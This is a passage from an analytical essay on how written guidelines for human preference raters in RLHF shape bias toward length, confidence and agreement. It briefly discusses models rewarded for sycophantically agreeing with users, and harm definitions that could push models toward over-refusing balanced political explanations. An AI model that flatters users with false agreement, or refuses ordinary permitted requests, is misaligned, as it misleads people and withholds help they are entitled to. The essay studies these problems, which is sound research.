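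### Where a definition may not be enough

The best evidence that clearer instructions work comes from questions about what a word covers, such as whether a lamp is furniture. Specific rules probably help in a similar way with "harmful", and asking about two criteria separately helps when raters would otherwise balance them differently. There is much less evidence that wording can stop raters from rewarding length, confidence or agreement.

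OpenAI, NVIDIA and *CHEEMS* all discouraged padding in their instructions to raters, but none reported a comparison with raters who had not received that instruction.

Raters' bias toward confident answers may be harder to correct, since an assertive tone swayed Hosking and colleagues' raters even when they were asked directly about factual errors. The effect might have been worse with a vaguer question. The only test for agreement is weak. Anthropic's raters leaned toward answers that wrongly agreed with the user despite the guidance about lying, but that guidance did not specifically mention agreement.

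Definitions may also have less effect here than in the survey experiments. Few people care whether a lamp counts as furniture, so they readily accept the definition they are given. But a rater who believes that a kind answer is more helpful than a blunt one may understand a definition that says otherwise and still resist it.

### What detailed guidelines cost

Detailed guidelines can introduce the bias that a developer wants to avoid. The helpfulness guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images and text, tell raters not to give a high score to a "brief or insufficiently detailed response". A rater who prefers long answers under these guidelines is following instructions. A pretest would show no reinterpretation, because the rater and the designers understand "helpful" in the same way.

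Definitions of harm can have similar side effects. *Safe RLHF* counts an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories. One category is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which the guidelines describe as discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. A rater who applied this description literally could mark a balanced explanation of an election as unsafe, and so contribute to over-refusal.

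Including examples in the instructions can also introduce bias. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases usually attributed to crowdworkers begin in the instructions that dataset creators write. The paper studies datasets for testing language understanding. It notes that some earlier projects gave crowdworkers minimal information so that they would use their imagination and not repeat the same patterns. The paper's argument applies most directly to red-teaming, where raters also write the text. In a preference comparison, raters who see three examples in which the shorter answer wins might learn to pick short answers, regardless of the accompanying explanation.

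Strict guidelines also narrow the range of views in the data. Dai and colleagues kept only candidates who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, which may have excluded people who understood the task but had a different idea of harm. They did not require complete agreement later, partly because that could introduce more of the research team's own biases. Losing these views matters most if the raters are meant to show what the public considers harmful.

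Finally, raters can keep only a few rules in mind. Glaese and colleagues limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue, so checking all 23 would take at least five sessions, or ten if two people judged every rule. The general rule took less work to check and also revealed harms that the researchers had not thought of. At least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general rule, about 3%, contained harmful statements that no specific harm rule covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. A developer who adopts specific rules therefore has good reason to keep a general question as well, and to ask raters what they had in mind when they answer "harmful" only to that question.
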